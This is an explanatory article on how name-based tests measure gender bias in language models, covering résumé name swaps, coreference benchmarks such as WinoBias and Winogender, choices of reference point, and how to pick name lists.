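# Measuring gender bias in language models with names: how the tests work and what their scores mean

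## What name-based bias tests are and where they come from

A name-based bias test is an experiment on a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Usually, the researcher gives the model two versions of a text that are identical except for a person's name, which suggests a woman in one and a man in the other, and checks whether the output changes. In the reverse form, the researcher repeatedly asks the model to make up a person with a given job and counts the women and the men. Much of this work concerns employment, such as who gets an interview, what salary a candidate should expect, or whether the nurse in a story is a woman or a man.

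Take one résumé and send it to a model twice, first as Emily's and then as Greg's. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a test of this kind on about 6,000 real American job advertisements. Their instructions tell the model to act as a hiring manager, show it one advertisement and one candidate's profile, and ask for a single word: "yes" for a phone screening or "no" for a rejection. The two profiles in a pair have the same schooling and the same work history. Over thousands of pairs this gives two rates of "yes", and the difference between them is the gender gap, the result for women's names minus the result for men's. If a model approves 41 of every 100 women's versions and 38 of every 100 men's versions, the gap is +3 percentage points. (Gao and colleagues subtract in the other order, so a plus sign in their results means an advantage for men.)

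Other researchers ask for more than a yes or no. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) put each of 25 women's names and 25 men's names on each of 120 résumés. They asked separately how qualified the candidate was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire the candidate, and how much to pay. The gender gap can favor women on one question and men on another.

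Some tests change more than the name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) presents the same administrator once as Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional, and once as Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" one. The work history, education and skills match word for word. The reason for this design is that real applications also carry several such cues at once. But a gap between Walker and Allen could come from any of these cues or their combination, so it can't be attributed to the name without a further comparison that keeps the adjectives the same. Keita and colleagues ran that comparison too, on 300 résumés.

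### The field experiments behind the design

The method is older than language models. Social scientists call it a correspondence experiment, a field study in which they send employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of identity, usually the name, and count the replies. British researchers were using it by 1970 to study how employers treated ethnic minorities. Most audits of language models copy the version in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), which studied race.

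Name-based bias tests grew out of a problem with labour statistics. A survey may show that Black workers earn less than white workers with the same education and experience, but employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, and those might explain the gap. Earlier researchers had tried to avoid this problem by training pairs of actors, one white and one from a minority, and sending them to the same interviews. But no two people match in everything an interviewer might notice, and the actors knew what the study was for.

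Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They typically sent four to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. At those rates, an applicant with a white-sounding name needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, compared with about 15 for an applicant with a Black-sounding name.

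Names were assigned to the résumés at random, so the two groups of applications were alike in everything else, including qualities that nobody thought to measure. In each group, 72 percent of the résumés listed a college degree, and average experience was 7.86 years in one group and 7.83 in the other. If the two groups are then treated more differently than chance would explain, the names must be the cause.

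Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge in a footnote that, strictly, they measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds, which is narrower than the effect of race. A name might also suggest social class, so they compared callbacks for individual first names with the education of mothers who had given their children those names, and found little relationship. Their outcome measure was also crude, because they counted callbacks rather than job offers or wages. Women applying for sales jobs got slightly more callbacks than men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

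In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger test of gender, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 very large companies, sampling up to 125 entry-level jobs from each company and sending up to eight applications to each job. They again assigned names at random, half of them distinctively female and half distinctively male. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance that an employer made contact within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points. The average gap between women and men was close to zero.

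That average could mislead readers into thinking that large American employers treat the sexes alike, when in fact the companies differed. After allowing for sampling error, Kline and colleagues estimated that the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, spread roughly evenly on both sides of zero. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men, though somewhat less strongly. The evidence for this spread is firmer than the evidence about any single company. At a strict error threshold, the researchers could name one firm that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women.

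Moving the experiment from employers to a language model improves it in one respect. Write $Y_i(F)$ for the outcome that résumé $i$ gets under a woman's name and $Y_i(M)$ for its outcome under a man's. The quantity of interest is the average of

$$Y_i(F) - Y_i(M)$$

over all the résumés. An employer who has read an application as Emily's cannot read the identical one afresh as Greg's, so a field experiment sees only one of the two terms for each application and relies on randomisation to make the group averages comparable. A model that gets each request separately has no memory of the last one. The researcher can observe both terms for the same résumé and simply subtract. This removes every difference between résumés. It does nothing about differences between names, since Emily and Greg may also suggest different ages or backgrounds, and that is one reason why audits use many names.

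### Scores from inside the model and scores from tasks

Computer scientists instead came to study gender bias through the way programs represent words. A word embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, often about 300 of them, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar they are.

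In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used this to build the word-embedding association test. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how fast people pair one concept with another. For a name $w$, a set $A$ of career words and a set $B$ of family words, the association is

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b).$$

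A positive value means the name is closer to the career words. Caliskan and colleagues computed it for eight men's names and eight women's names, and the two averages were 1.81 standard deviations apart, with the men's names on the career side. They also ran a similar test on names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés, using pleasant and unpleasant words in place of career and family words. The white-sounding names were closer to the pleasant words.

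A score of this kind is an intrinsic metric because it is computed from the model's internal representations, without the model performing a task. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) argue in *Choose Your Lenses* that a hypothetical program for filtering job applications would clearly harm women if it passed over qualified women more often than qualified men, but that the consequences are unclear when "career" is closer to men's names in an embedding. They therefore urge researchers to use extrinsic metrics, which score what a model does on a task, such as rating a résumé or writing a story.

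The best-known early extrinsic tests use pronouns. In 2018 two teams working independently wrote sentences to test programs that do coreference resolution, which means working out which person a word like "she" refers to. Their papers share the main title *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) called their set WinoBias. Its 3,160 sentences cover 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women according to US labour statistics. A typical sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", which is paired with the same sentence using "she". The physician is the right answer both times. A program passes if it is as accurate on sentences that go against the stereotype as on sentences that follow it. All three programs that Zhao and colleagues tried failed. On a 100-point accuracy scale, they scored an average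 of 21.1 points lower on the sentences that went against the stereotype.

The other set is Winogender, introduced by Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each of its 720 sentences mentions someone by occupation and one other person, such as a paramedic and a passenger, and has a pronoun ("she", "he" or "they") that refers to one of them. Most human readers chose the intended person in 718 of the sentences. When Rudinger and colleagues changed only "he" to "she", a program built on hand-written rules changed its answer in 68 percent of cases, a statistical one in 28 percent and a neural one in 13 percent. Programs can also exaggerate real gender gaps. Women held 38.5 percent of manager jobs in the United States, yet none of the three programs ever took a manager to be a woman.

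Both teams warned that although failing one of these tests is good evidence of bias, passing does not show that a program is free of it. A few hundred or a few thousand sentences about occupations cover very little of what the program might do.

### How the boundary blurred

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" suited the technology of the time. An embedding was a component, and engineers built a separate program on top of it, so one could measure bias in the embedding alone or in the whole program. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared the two kinds of score, and whether they agree has been disputed since. A chat model is both the component and the finished program, so one can give it a WinoBias sentence and ask who "she" refers to.

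*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) explains why the old distinction between intrinsic and task-based measures no longer holds. A researcher can give a model the words "accountant is" and read off the probability it assigns to "he" as the next word. Some researchers call that number intrinsic because the model hasn't produced any text. The researcher can also have the model complete the phrase ten thousand times and count how often "he" comes next. That looks like a task, but with enough repetitions the share of completions with "he" converges on the same probability, so the two measures differ only in how the code is written.

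Small changes to the question can also change what a familiar dataset measures. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) uses only the WinoBias sentences it treats as ambiguous and offers the model three choices, the two occupations and "unknown". This measures whether the model will guess at all, whereas the original test measured whether a program is as accurate on sentences that go against the stereotype as on sentences that follow it. Some authors also use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) calls a bias intrinsic if it is already in the general-purpose model and extrinsic if it enters during later training for a particular job. The older distinction, between a number taken from inside the model (intrinsic) and a record of what the model does (extrinsic), remains the useful one for name tests,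 which are extrinsic in that sense.

Early research, around 2016 and 2017, focused mainly on word embeddings. Task benchmarks followed, with WinoBias and Winogender in 2018 and Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies from which a model must predict the person's occupation, in 2019. Work on internal associations continued during this time. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces that work from single words to whole sentences, and then to datasets that test whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one. Since 2023, the focus has shifted to audits of chat models, which follow the design of the correspondence experiment and sometimes reuse its names, as Gao and colleagues did. Keita and colleagues reviewed these audits and found that they cover job recommendations, reference letters, hiring emails, résumé scores and salaries,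 mostly one at a time and with different candidates. As a result, when two audits disagree, readers often can't tell whether the models differ or only the tasks.

### Two directions of test

A name-to-outcome test gives the model a name and records the job, rating, choice or pay it assigns, as in "Here is Emily Walker's résumé; what salary should she get?" A role-to-name test gives the model a job or role and records the gender of the person it invents, as in "Write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a plumber." Lum and colleagues used almost that wording with the 40 WinoBias occupations. They also asked for short profiles of imaginary customers, including name, age and gender.

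Results from one kind of test can't replace results from the other. A model might offer Emily and Greg the same nursing salary but still write stories in which nineteen out of twenty nurses are women. The people who could be harmed also differ. Unequal salary offers could harm job applicants, while skewed stories could harm a child who hears many about female nurses.

Unlike WinoBias, neither kind of test has an answer key. There is no correct rating for Emily Walker's résumé, so the researcher can only check whether the model gives it the same rating under Greg's name. The plumber story is even harder to score. The model can make the child a boy or a girl or leave the gender unstated, and someone has to decide what mix of boys and girls over a hundred stories would count as unbiased.

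### Validity and reliability

Any such score can lack construct validity or reliability, two concepts from psychological testing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement or changes something that should not matter, such as the layout of a résumé.

*WinoPron* (2024), a later revision of the Winogender dataset, points out that the original analysis treats "he", "him" and "his" as interchangeable. Programs handle some of these grammatical forms less accurately than others. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the program links surgeons with men, or only that it is bad at sentences with "him" in them. A score that adds up wrong answers mixes the two, even if it is computed carefully.

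The tests can also be unreliable for more mundane reasons. Keita and colleagues list factors that earlier studies have found to shift results, including the request's template, its wording, résumé edits unrelated to identity, and even the number of pieces into which a model splits a name before processing it. Sometimes a model gives different replies to identical requests.

A reliable score can still be invalid. Suppose a test describes Mrs. Walker as an understanding professional and Mr. Allen as a technical one, and the gap between them is the same on every repetition and under every wording. It would still be wrong to report that gap as the effect of a woman's name, because part of it may come from the adjectives.

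## Deciding what the score should measure and what counts as no bias

"Gender bias" in a language model can mean at least two things. The model may treat people unequally, for example by suggesting a lower salary for Emily than for Greg. Researchers call this an allocational harm, because somebody gets less of a resource or an opportunity. The model may also portray women and men unequally, for example by making nearly every surgeon in its stories a man. This is a representational harm, a category that also includes insults and leaving a group out altogether. Anyone who runs a test has to decide which kind of bias it should measure before picking names or jobs.

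A name-to-outcome test mainly measures treatment, and a role-to-name test measures portrayal. A hundred fictional male surgeons support a claim about hiring only if we assume that a model that writes surgeons as men will also rate women lower when they apply to be surgeons. That may be true, but counting characters is no evidence for it. A single output can also involve both harms. If a model writes reference letters for Emily and Greg, the letters portray the two candidates, and once someone sends them, they become part of how an employer treats those candidates.

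Researchers have often mixed up the harm of unfair allocation with the harm of demeaning portrayal. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) compared the motives given in 146 papers on bias in language technology with the techniques those papers proposed. Thirty papers gave unfair allocation as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many authors warned that stereotypes might distort résumé filters and then measured only the stereotypes. Another 23 papers gave a vague motive or none. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to treat a demeaning portrayal as a harm in its own right, whether or not it affects who gets a job.

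In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett et al. (2021) examined four benchmarks, including WinoBias and Winogender, and found unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is and how a sentence expresses one. Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, cite that work in listing ambiguous sentences, unclear or inconsistent stereotypes and bad grammar as faults in such datasets. Bad grammar matters, since a model may prefer one sentence of a pair simply because the other is badly written.

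### From a concept to a number

Bias, like intelligence or social class, is not directly observable. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows an approach from the social sciences that distinguishes the unobservable concept (the construct), the definition a researcher gives it, and the quantity the researcher computes. Assumptions connect the three, so a score measures bias only to the extent that those assumptions hold.

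Their clearest example comes from American health care, where some providers use software to choose patients for programmes of extra support. The concept to be measured is how much a patient would benefit. The software's developers defined this as having the greatest need for care, then used the expected cost of care to measure need. But Black and white patients with similar needs had run up very different costs because they had different access to care, so the software could predict costs perfectly and still choose the wrong patients. In one such system, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black.

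In a résumé test, the concept is unequal treatment of women and men. One possible definition is that a candidate would get a different answer if she were a man with the same record. The quantity is the gender gap in ratings. To use that gap as a measure of bias under this definition, a researcher has to assume that the model treats Emily as a woman, that her name conveys no other information, such as class or age, and that a rating on a ten-point scale has some bearing on what an employer would do.

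For a story test, the concept is stereotyped portrayal, and a natural definition is that the model links a job to one gender more than it should. The quantity measured is the share of women among the people the model invents. Applying the definition requires choosing a share that counts as no bias, and the count itself can't determine what that share should be. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, a 2025 paper, calls the step from a vague concept to an explicit definition "systematization" and argues that it is especially hard for generative models because their outputs depend so much on context.

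Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness metrics are disputes about how to define fairness. They discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk label meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct, but when the two groups reoffend at different rates, a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards at once. Someone has to choose between them, which Jacobs and Wallach call a choice of values. Choosing a reference point for fictional lawyers is also a choice of values.

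What a score should measure also depends on how people will use it. Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, call a measure "actionable" to the degree that its results let people make informed decisions, such as retraining a model or not releasing it. Their example is a résumé-screening system that Amazon began building in 2014. Amazon learned that the system ranked women lower and penalised, among other things, the word "women's" on a résumé. The company first edited the software to ignore such terms and later stopped using it to rank candidates.

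Delobelle and colleagues reviewed 146 papers that propose bias measures. In a quarter of them, they couldn't work out which concept of bias the measure was meant to capture. About a third of those unclear papers cited the 2020 survey that had described this problem. Of all 146 papers, 77 percent named an ideal score, but only about a third of these discussed why it was ideal or what it meant.

### Three reference points

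The simplest reference point is equal shares, under which half of the people a model invents for any job should be women. It needs no data and never goes out of date. The best argument for it is that a storyteller has no duty to copy today's labour market, which past discrimination helped to produce.

Some users, however, want realism. In the labour figures that Döll and colleagues use, 4.4 percent of American roofers are women, so a model that makes half its roofers women would be of little use to a firm that sells roofing tools and wants realistic invented customers. A model can also produce as many women as men but describe them differently. *More of the Same* (2025) found that models describe women and men in the same occupations in stereotyped ways, and warns that adding more women may spread more of the harmful portrayals.

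The second candidate is each job's actual share of women, which most researchers take from an annual table by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2025, according to figures reproduced in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), women were 47.1 percent of all employed Americans and 87.3 percent of registered nurses. Comparing a model with actual shares shows whether it copies existing imbalances or exaggerates them. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared people invented by four models with labour data for 41 occupations. The invented nurses and childcare workers were women even more often than in reality, and the truck drivers and electricians were men even more often. A score measured against equal shares would combine this exaggeration with the existing imbalance. Blodgett and colleagues count language that misrepresents a group's share of the population as a representational harm.

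But using labour-force shares makes existing segregation the standard. A model that made 97 percent of its electricians men would score almost perfectly. The shares also come from one country and one year, while people use the same model everywhere. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019), which compared pictures on four websites with labour statistics, offers as a compromise a second comparison that gives credit for errors that go against a stereotype, such as showing too many women as civil engineers. It is reasonable to want to reward such errors, but the score then combines accuracy with social merit, and a reader can't work out either one from the total.

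The third candidate is what people believe about a job. In 2003 Kennison and Trofe, in *Comprehending Pronouns*, published a study for which participants had rated 405 nouns by gender stereotype. The seven-point scale ran from "stereotypically female" to "stereotypically male", according to *stereotypical gender effects in 2016*, a blog post about an attempt to replicate the study. To compare the ratings with a model's output, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, a study of stories about 106 occupations, turn each one into a percentage of men:

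$$\text{percent male} = \frac{\text{rating} - 1}{6} \times 100.$$

A rating of 1 becomes 0 percent men, 4 becomes 50 percent and 7 becomes 100 percent.

If the score is meant to measure stereotyping, people's beliefs are the obvious benchmark, since a stereotype is a belief. There is also evidence that models follow beliefs more closely than statistics. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models of that year sentences like "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They chose the jobs by people's ratings because they expected the models' training text to reflect people's beliefs more than official statistics. The models' answers matched the ratings better than the labour figures, and exaggerated both.

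Ratings are a strange definition of "no bias", though, because a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce the public's stereotypes. The ratings are better suited to labelling which jobs people stereotype, and in which direction.

The conversion to percentages is also less reliable than it looks, because someone who gives "lawyer" a 4 may mean that half of lawyers are men, or only that the word brings neither gender to mind. Other studies avoid this by asking raters directly to what extent a group is made up of women or men. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, compared such estimates with real shares, mostly British, for 290 occupations. The two had similar averages and correlated strongly, so beliefs are far from arbitrary, but they are not interchangeable with labour data. Across the 106 occupations in the story study, the median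 job is 47.3 percent male by labour statistics and 56.5 percent male by the converted Kennison and Trofe ratings.

The choice of reference point can reverse a finding even when the outputs stay the same. Döll and colleagues had four models, all now superseded, choose pronouns and suggest first names for people in 45 occupations. They scored the results separately by average distance from equal shares and from US workforce shares. GPT-4o's results were closest to equal shares when it suggested names, but closest to workforce shares when it completed a sentence with a pronoun, so which task shows less bias depends on the reference point. Döll and colleagues write that either distribution can count as fair, depending on the context and the model's purpose.

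### Seventy women in a hundred lawyers

Suppose a model writes a hundred stories about a lawyer, and the lawyer is a woman in seventy of them. The score against equal shares is 70 − 50, or +20 percentage points. The other two scores require a labour share and a rating. Assume that women are 40 percent of lawyers and that raters put the job at 4.3 on the seven-point scale, which converts to 55 percent men and 45 percent women. These two values are not published figures, but they fit Evan Chen and colleagues' description of lawyer as a neutral or slightly male-oriented job.

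The table compares this with a model that makes 70 percent of its nurses women. The labour share for nurses is the real 2025 figure, but their rating of 1.6 is again assumed.

| Reference point | Women expected among lawyers | Score for lawyers | Women expected among nurses | Score for nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +20 | 50% | +20 |
| Labour-force shares | 40% (assumed) | +30 | 87.3% | −17.3 |
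| Stereotype ratings | 45% (assumed) | +25 | 90% (assumed) | −20 |

For lawyers, the model produces more women than expected by all three reference points, and only the size of the excess differs. Changing the assumed values would reverse this only if women made up more than 70 percent of lawyers or the rating fell below 2.8, which converts to 30 percent men. Someone who wants equal numbers will see the excess as a skew towards women, while someone worried about stereotypes will see a model that goes against a mild one. For nurses, the same 70 percent is too many women by equal shares but too few by the other two reference points.

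Researchers who only want to label jobs as male or female face a similar problem. HumanCentric-Scenes-AI, a dataset of AI-generated pictures and video, labels each job by its majority gender. Women are 41.1 percent of newscasters, so the dataset treats newscaster as a male job, and a picture of a female newscaster from the image generator Midjourney counts as going against the stereotype. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) labels a job male or female only if that gender makes up at least 60 percent of its workers. Men are 58.9 percent of newscasters, so under that rule the job is neutral and the same picture has no stereotype to follow or break. The hypothetical lawyers, at exactly 60 percent men, would count as a male job, but would become neutral if women's share rose by one point.

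### Why a name swap needs no outside standard

This problem doesn't arise when a researcher submits the same résumé under two names, such as Emily and Greg. The researcher compares Emily's result with Greg's, and without bias the expected difference is zero, whatever share of the profession is women. A gap is unequal treatment even if someone defends it by arguing that the model should use general information about women and men when it evaluates Emily.

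Treating a score of zero as no bias is also a value judgement, though a much less disputed one. It rests on the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, which philosophers and computer scientists call individual fairness. Jacobs and Wallach point out that people disagree about who counts as similar, but there is very little room for disagreement when two candidates have word-for-word identical records.

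When the résumés differ in more than the name, the researcher has to choose a baseline for the model's selections. If a model picks ten people from a pool of real applicants and four are women, the researcher needs to know what share of the pool, or of its qualified members, were women, and has to justify using that share as the baseline.

### OccuGender and the missing ideal

*Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022) sets out five requirements for a bias measure and introduces OccuGender, a benchmark built to meet them. OccuGender closely resembles the role-to-name test. It gives the model a job and records the probability the model assigns to male, female and other continuations, such as "he", "she" and "they".

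Their first requirement is that researchers choose the jobs and the sentences independently. If a benchmark's author writes a special sentence for each stereotype, nobody can tell whether the model is responding to the stereotype or to the rest of the sentence. In early trials, for instance, Yuen Chen and colleagues found that models often linked active phrasing, as in "gave me suggestions", with men. OccuGender therefore puts each of 40 jobs into each of 50 sentence templates and averages over the templates. For a job $s$ and a gender $g$, the estimate is

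$$P(g \mid \text{do}(s)) \approx \frac{1}{50} \sum_{t=1}^{50} P(g \mid s, t),$$

where $t$ is a template and "do" means that the researcher sets the job instead of letting it vary along with the wording. The result is the effect of the job averaged over these templates, and other templates might give a different one.

The second requirement is objective labels for what counts as a stereotyped job. OccuGender uses the 20 most female and 20 most male occupations in the 2021 US labour data, which avoids disagreements between human raters. These labels are only partly objective, because the shares are recorded facts but using them to represent stereotypes is a choice. Kotek and colleagues chose the opposite for a good reason. The choice probably matters little at the extremes, because hardly anyone thinks of a job that is 94 percent male as women's work.

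Third, the model should have few possible answers. There are countless ways to express a stereotype about women but only a few pronouns, so the benchmark gives the model a job and tests which gender it assigns. This makes scoring cleaner but excludes open-ended outputs, such as career advice, where a stereotype might do the most damage. Fourth, the benchmark should test both explicit bias, by asking outright for the gender of a person with a given job, and implicit bias, by checking which pronoun the model uses in passing. Fifth, it should include non-binary people. OccuGender has a third category for them, but that category also covers answers that leave the gender open, so a "they" could mean either.

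The list has no requirement to say what an unbiased model would do. Yuen Chen and colleagues deliberately leave this out to keep the benchmark usable in different contexts. They write that the ideal model gives women and men the same probability if the goal is balance, and gives a gender-neutral answer if the goal is to assume nothing about gender. Delobelle and colleagues would object that people can't act on a score without knowing which result to aim for, and that a measure's creators are best placed to say. Both positions are defensible, but if the ideal is left open, whoever runs the benchmark has to choose one and give reasons.

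How biased a model appears depends on what counts as no bias. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was asked directly about the 20 jobs with the highest share of women, it gave 85.3 percent of the probability to female answers, 8.3 percent to male answers and 6.4 percent to the third category. Women hold 89.2 percent of those jobs on average. If the model should match labour-force shares, it gave female answers about four points too little, and if it should split its answers equally between women and men, it gave them 35 points too much. If it should assume nothing about gender, the roughly 94 percent it gave to female and male answers combined was misplaced.

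## Choosing names that stand for gender

A name-to-outcome test needs two lists of first names, one that suggests women and one that suggests men. Most researchers start from birth records. The US Social Security Administration publishes how many girls and boys received each name in each year, and researchers can use those counts to calculate the share of a name's bearers who are female. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) puts that share at 99.9 percent for Khadijah, 29.7 percent for Dakota and 0.5 percent for Luis.

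Birth counts leave out race, so researchers who want to control for it need a second source. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) gives the racial make-up of 136,000 first names, based on the voter files of six Southern states. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) does the same for 4,250 names from mortgage applications. Both sources cover only part of the country's population, and a name's racial make-up may differ in the rest of it.

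### Building the two lists

The next decision is how one-sided a name has to be. An and colleagues wanted the whole range, so they sorted 470 names into ten bands, from under 2 percent female to over 98 percent. An audit that only compares women with men needs just the two ends, because ambiguous names dilute the result. Suppose a model's reaction to a name is proportional to how probable it considers a woman. If that probability averages $f_W$ over the women's list and $f_M$ over the men's list, then

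$$\text{measured gap} = (f_W - f_M) \times \text{gap for perfectly clear names}.$$

If the average share of women among people with each name is 0.98 for one list and 0.02 for the other, the test captures 96 percent of the gap between how the model treats women and men. If the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, it captures only half the gap, so the same model looks about half as biased.

This formula uses the model's own probabilities, which birth records only approximate. An and colleagues checked how closely the two match by asking four small open models from 2024 whether a person with each name was male or female. The probability of "female" correlated with the recorded female shares at 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 in Mistral-7B. *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* reports a survey in which 990 people in Flanders also readily identified the gender behind 180 names of Belgian, Moroccan,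 Turkish, Congolese and Polish origin, though they often could not tell the origin.

A list of names may not signal gender reliably. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses 36 full names from six groups, including Kurdish, Roma and Han Chinese, a wider range than most audits cover. But nobody checked the names with human raters, and the Chinese women's names include Zihan, which parents also give to boys.

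Stricter thresholds leave fewer names to choose from. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept white, Asian and Hispanic first names only if at least 90 percent of the people with the name belonged to that group. They had to accept 80 percent for Black names because fewer of them reach 90 percent. Setting thresholds for both race and gender leaves even fewer names, which is why An and colleagues had few ambiguous ones.

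The two lists should then match in everything except gender, as far as records allow. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage, gives every profile six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders, so the names for each gender cover the same racial groups. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of housing advice, draws surnames separately from a list of ten so that they don't reinforce what the first name suggests.

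The number of names a test needs depends on how much individual names vary. Any one name has quirks, such as a famous bearer, which is partly why researchers treat names as a random sample. The error from these quirks shrinks with the square root of the number of names, so 50 names leave about a quarter as much error as 3. *Auditing a Moving Target* uses three names per gender in each group, and Gerszberg and colleagues used the 25 most common names for each gender.

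Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, drew three lists of names from three sources, with little overlap. Each list had 50 names for each combination of race (Black or white) and gender. They attached the names to people asking for medical, legal or salary advice and compared the results with those from a prompt with no name. The changes caused by the names correlated at about 0.99 between lists. This is weak evidence that two lists would yield the same gap between groups, because the changes caused by Black and white names also correlated at about 0.99. The correlation between lists may therefore mostly reflect the effect of including any name at all.

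### What else a name signals

An and colleagues put the names Khadijah and Luis into the same biography and asked Llama-3.1-8B for the person's occupation. The biography described someone "inspired by God" to write daily devotionals for sports fans. The model correctly answered "pastor" for Luis but answered "journalist" for Khadijah.

Gender could explain the result, since only 24 percent of the pastors in that collection of biographies are women, but so could religion alone. Khadijah was the name of Muhammad's first wife, and few Muslims are Christian pastors. The names also differ in race, since Luis suggests a Hispanic man and many Americans would take Khadijah for a Black woman. People associate race with class and nationality too. When Crabtree and colleagues asked 4,026 people in the United States about 600 full names, respondents thought that people with Hispanic names were about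 20 percentage points less likely to be citizens than people with white names. They also expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes.

More names help separate these explanations. Alejandra and Margarete also got "journalist", though neither name suggests Islam, and Logan and Jerre got "pastor". Gender looks like the better explanation, but An and colleagues rightly call such examples anecdotal.

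No list of names removes the problem completely. When Morla and colleagues asked models what the names in their study signalled, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the social class they inferred followed race. Morla and colleagues conclude that any gap between a model's responses to different names reflects everything the names signal. The problem is smaller for tests of gender than for tests of race. Sisters and brothers grow up with the same race, religion and class, so researchers can find women's and men's names from the same communities, whereas names that differ in race nearly always differ in perceived class too.

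Names also suggest age because fashions in names change quickly, though age is harder to see in Khadijah and Luis. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) separated age from gender by listing the 500 most popular girls' names and the 500 most popular boys' names of both the 1980s and the 2010s. Each model answered 60,000 times, choosing which of two names better fitted the blank in a sentence such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025". Half of the rounds compared names of the same gender from different decades, and the rest compared a girls' name with a boys' name from the same decade.

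The order of the names mattered most, and the models favoured whichever came first by odds of between 2.5 to 1 and 22 to 1. Gender had the next largest effect, and all the models favoured women's names. Moving a man's name into second place raised the odds of choosing the other name by a factor of 1.28 to 2.20. Age, popularity and race followed, in that order. The published coefficients give a factor of 0.93 to 1.90 in favour of names from the 1980s, but the article's text gives a wider range that does not follow from them.

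The age result is hard to call a bias. Some of the sentences mention a 45th birthday or a 20th high-school reunion, which nobody born in the 2010s can have had, so Jennifer is the correct choice over Harper there. The article's abstract refers to six models, but its results cover five, and it gives inconsistent sizes for two of those. All the models are small and from an older generation, and a forced choice between two names is very different from a decision about a person. The two-decade design is still worth copying, because if the women's names on a list sound thirty years older than the men's, age may account for part of the gender gap.

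### Names inside the model

Two lists of names that look well matched to a person can still differ in how a language model splits them into tokens, the whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary that it processes. A common name is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) examined 5,748 American first names and found that white names and men's names were the most likely to be single tokens in BERT, a language model from 2018. An apparent gender gap might therefore be partly due to differences in how familiar the names are to the model.

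To separate the effect of a name's token count from the effects of race and gender, An and Rudinger chose up to 30 names for each combination of the three, 686 in all. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and recorded how often BERT chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. With Nichelle in the question, for example, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. The rates for hundreds of words made up each name's profile. If BERT treated two groups of names alike, guessing a name's group from its profile would be right about half the time.

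The method worked almost every time for most pairs of groups, including those that differed only in race, most that differed only in gender, and those that differed only in token count. Demographics and tokenisation each had an effect when the other was held fixed. The pattern was weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other models of that period.

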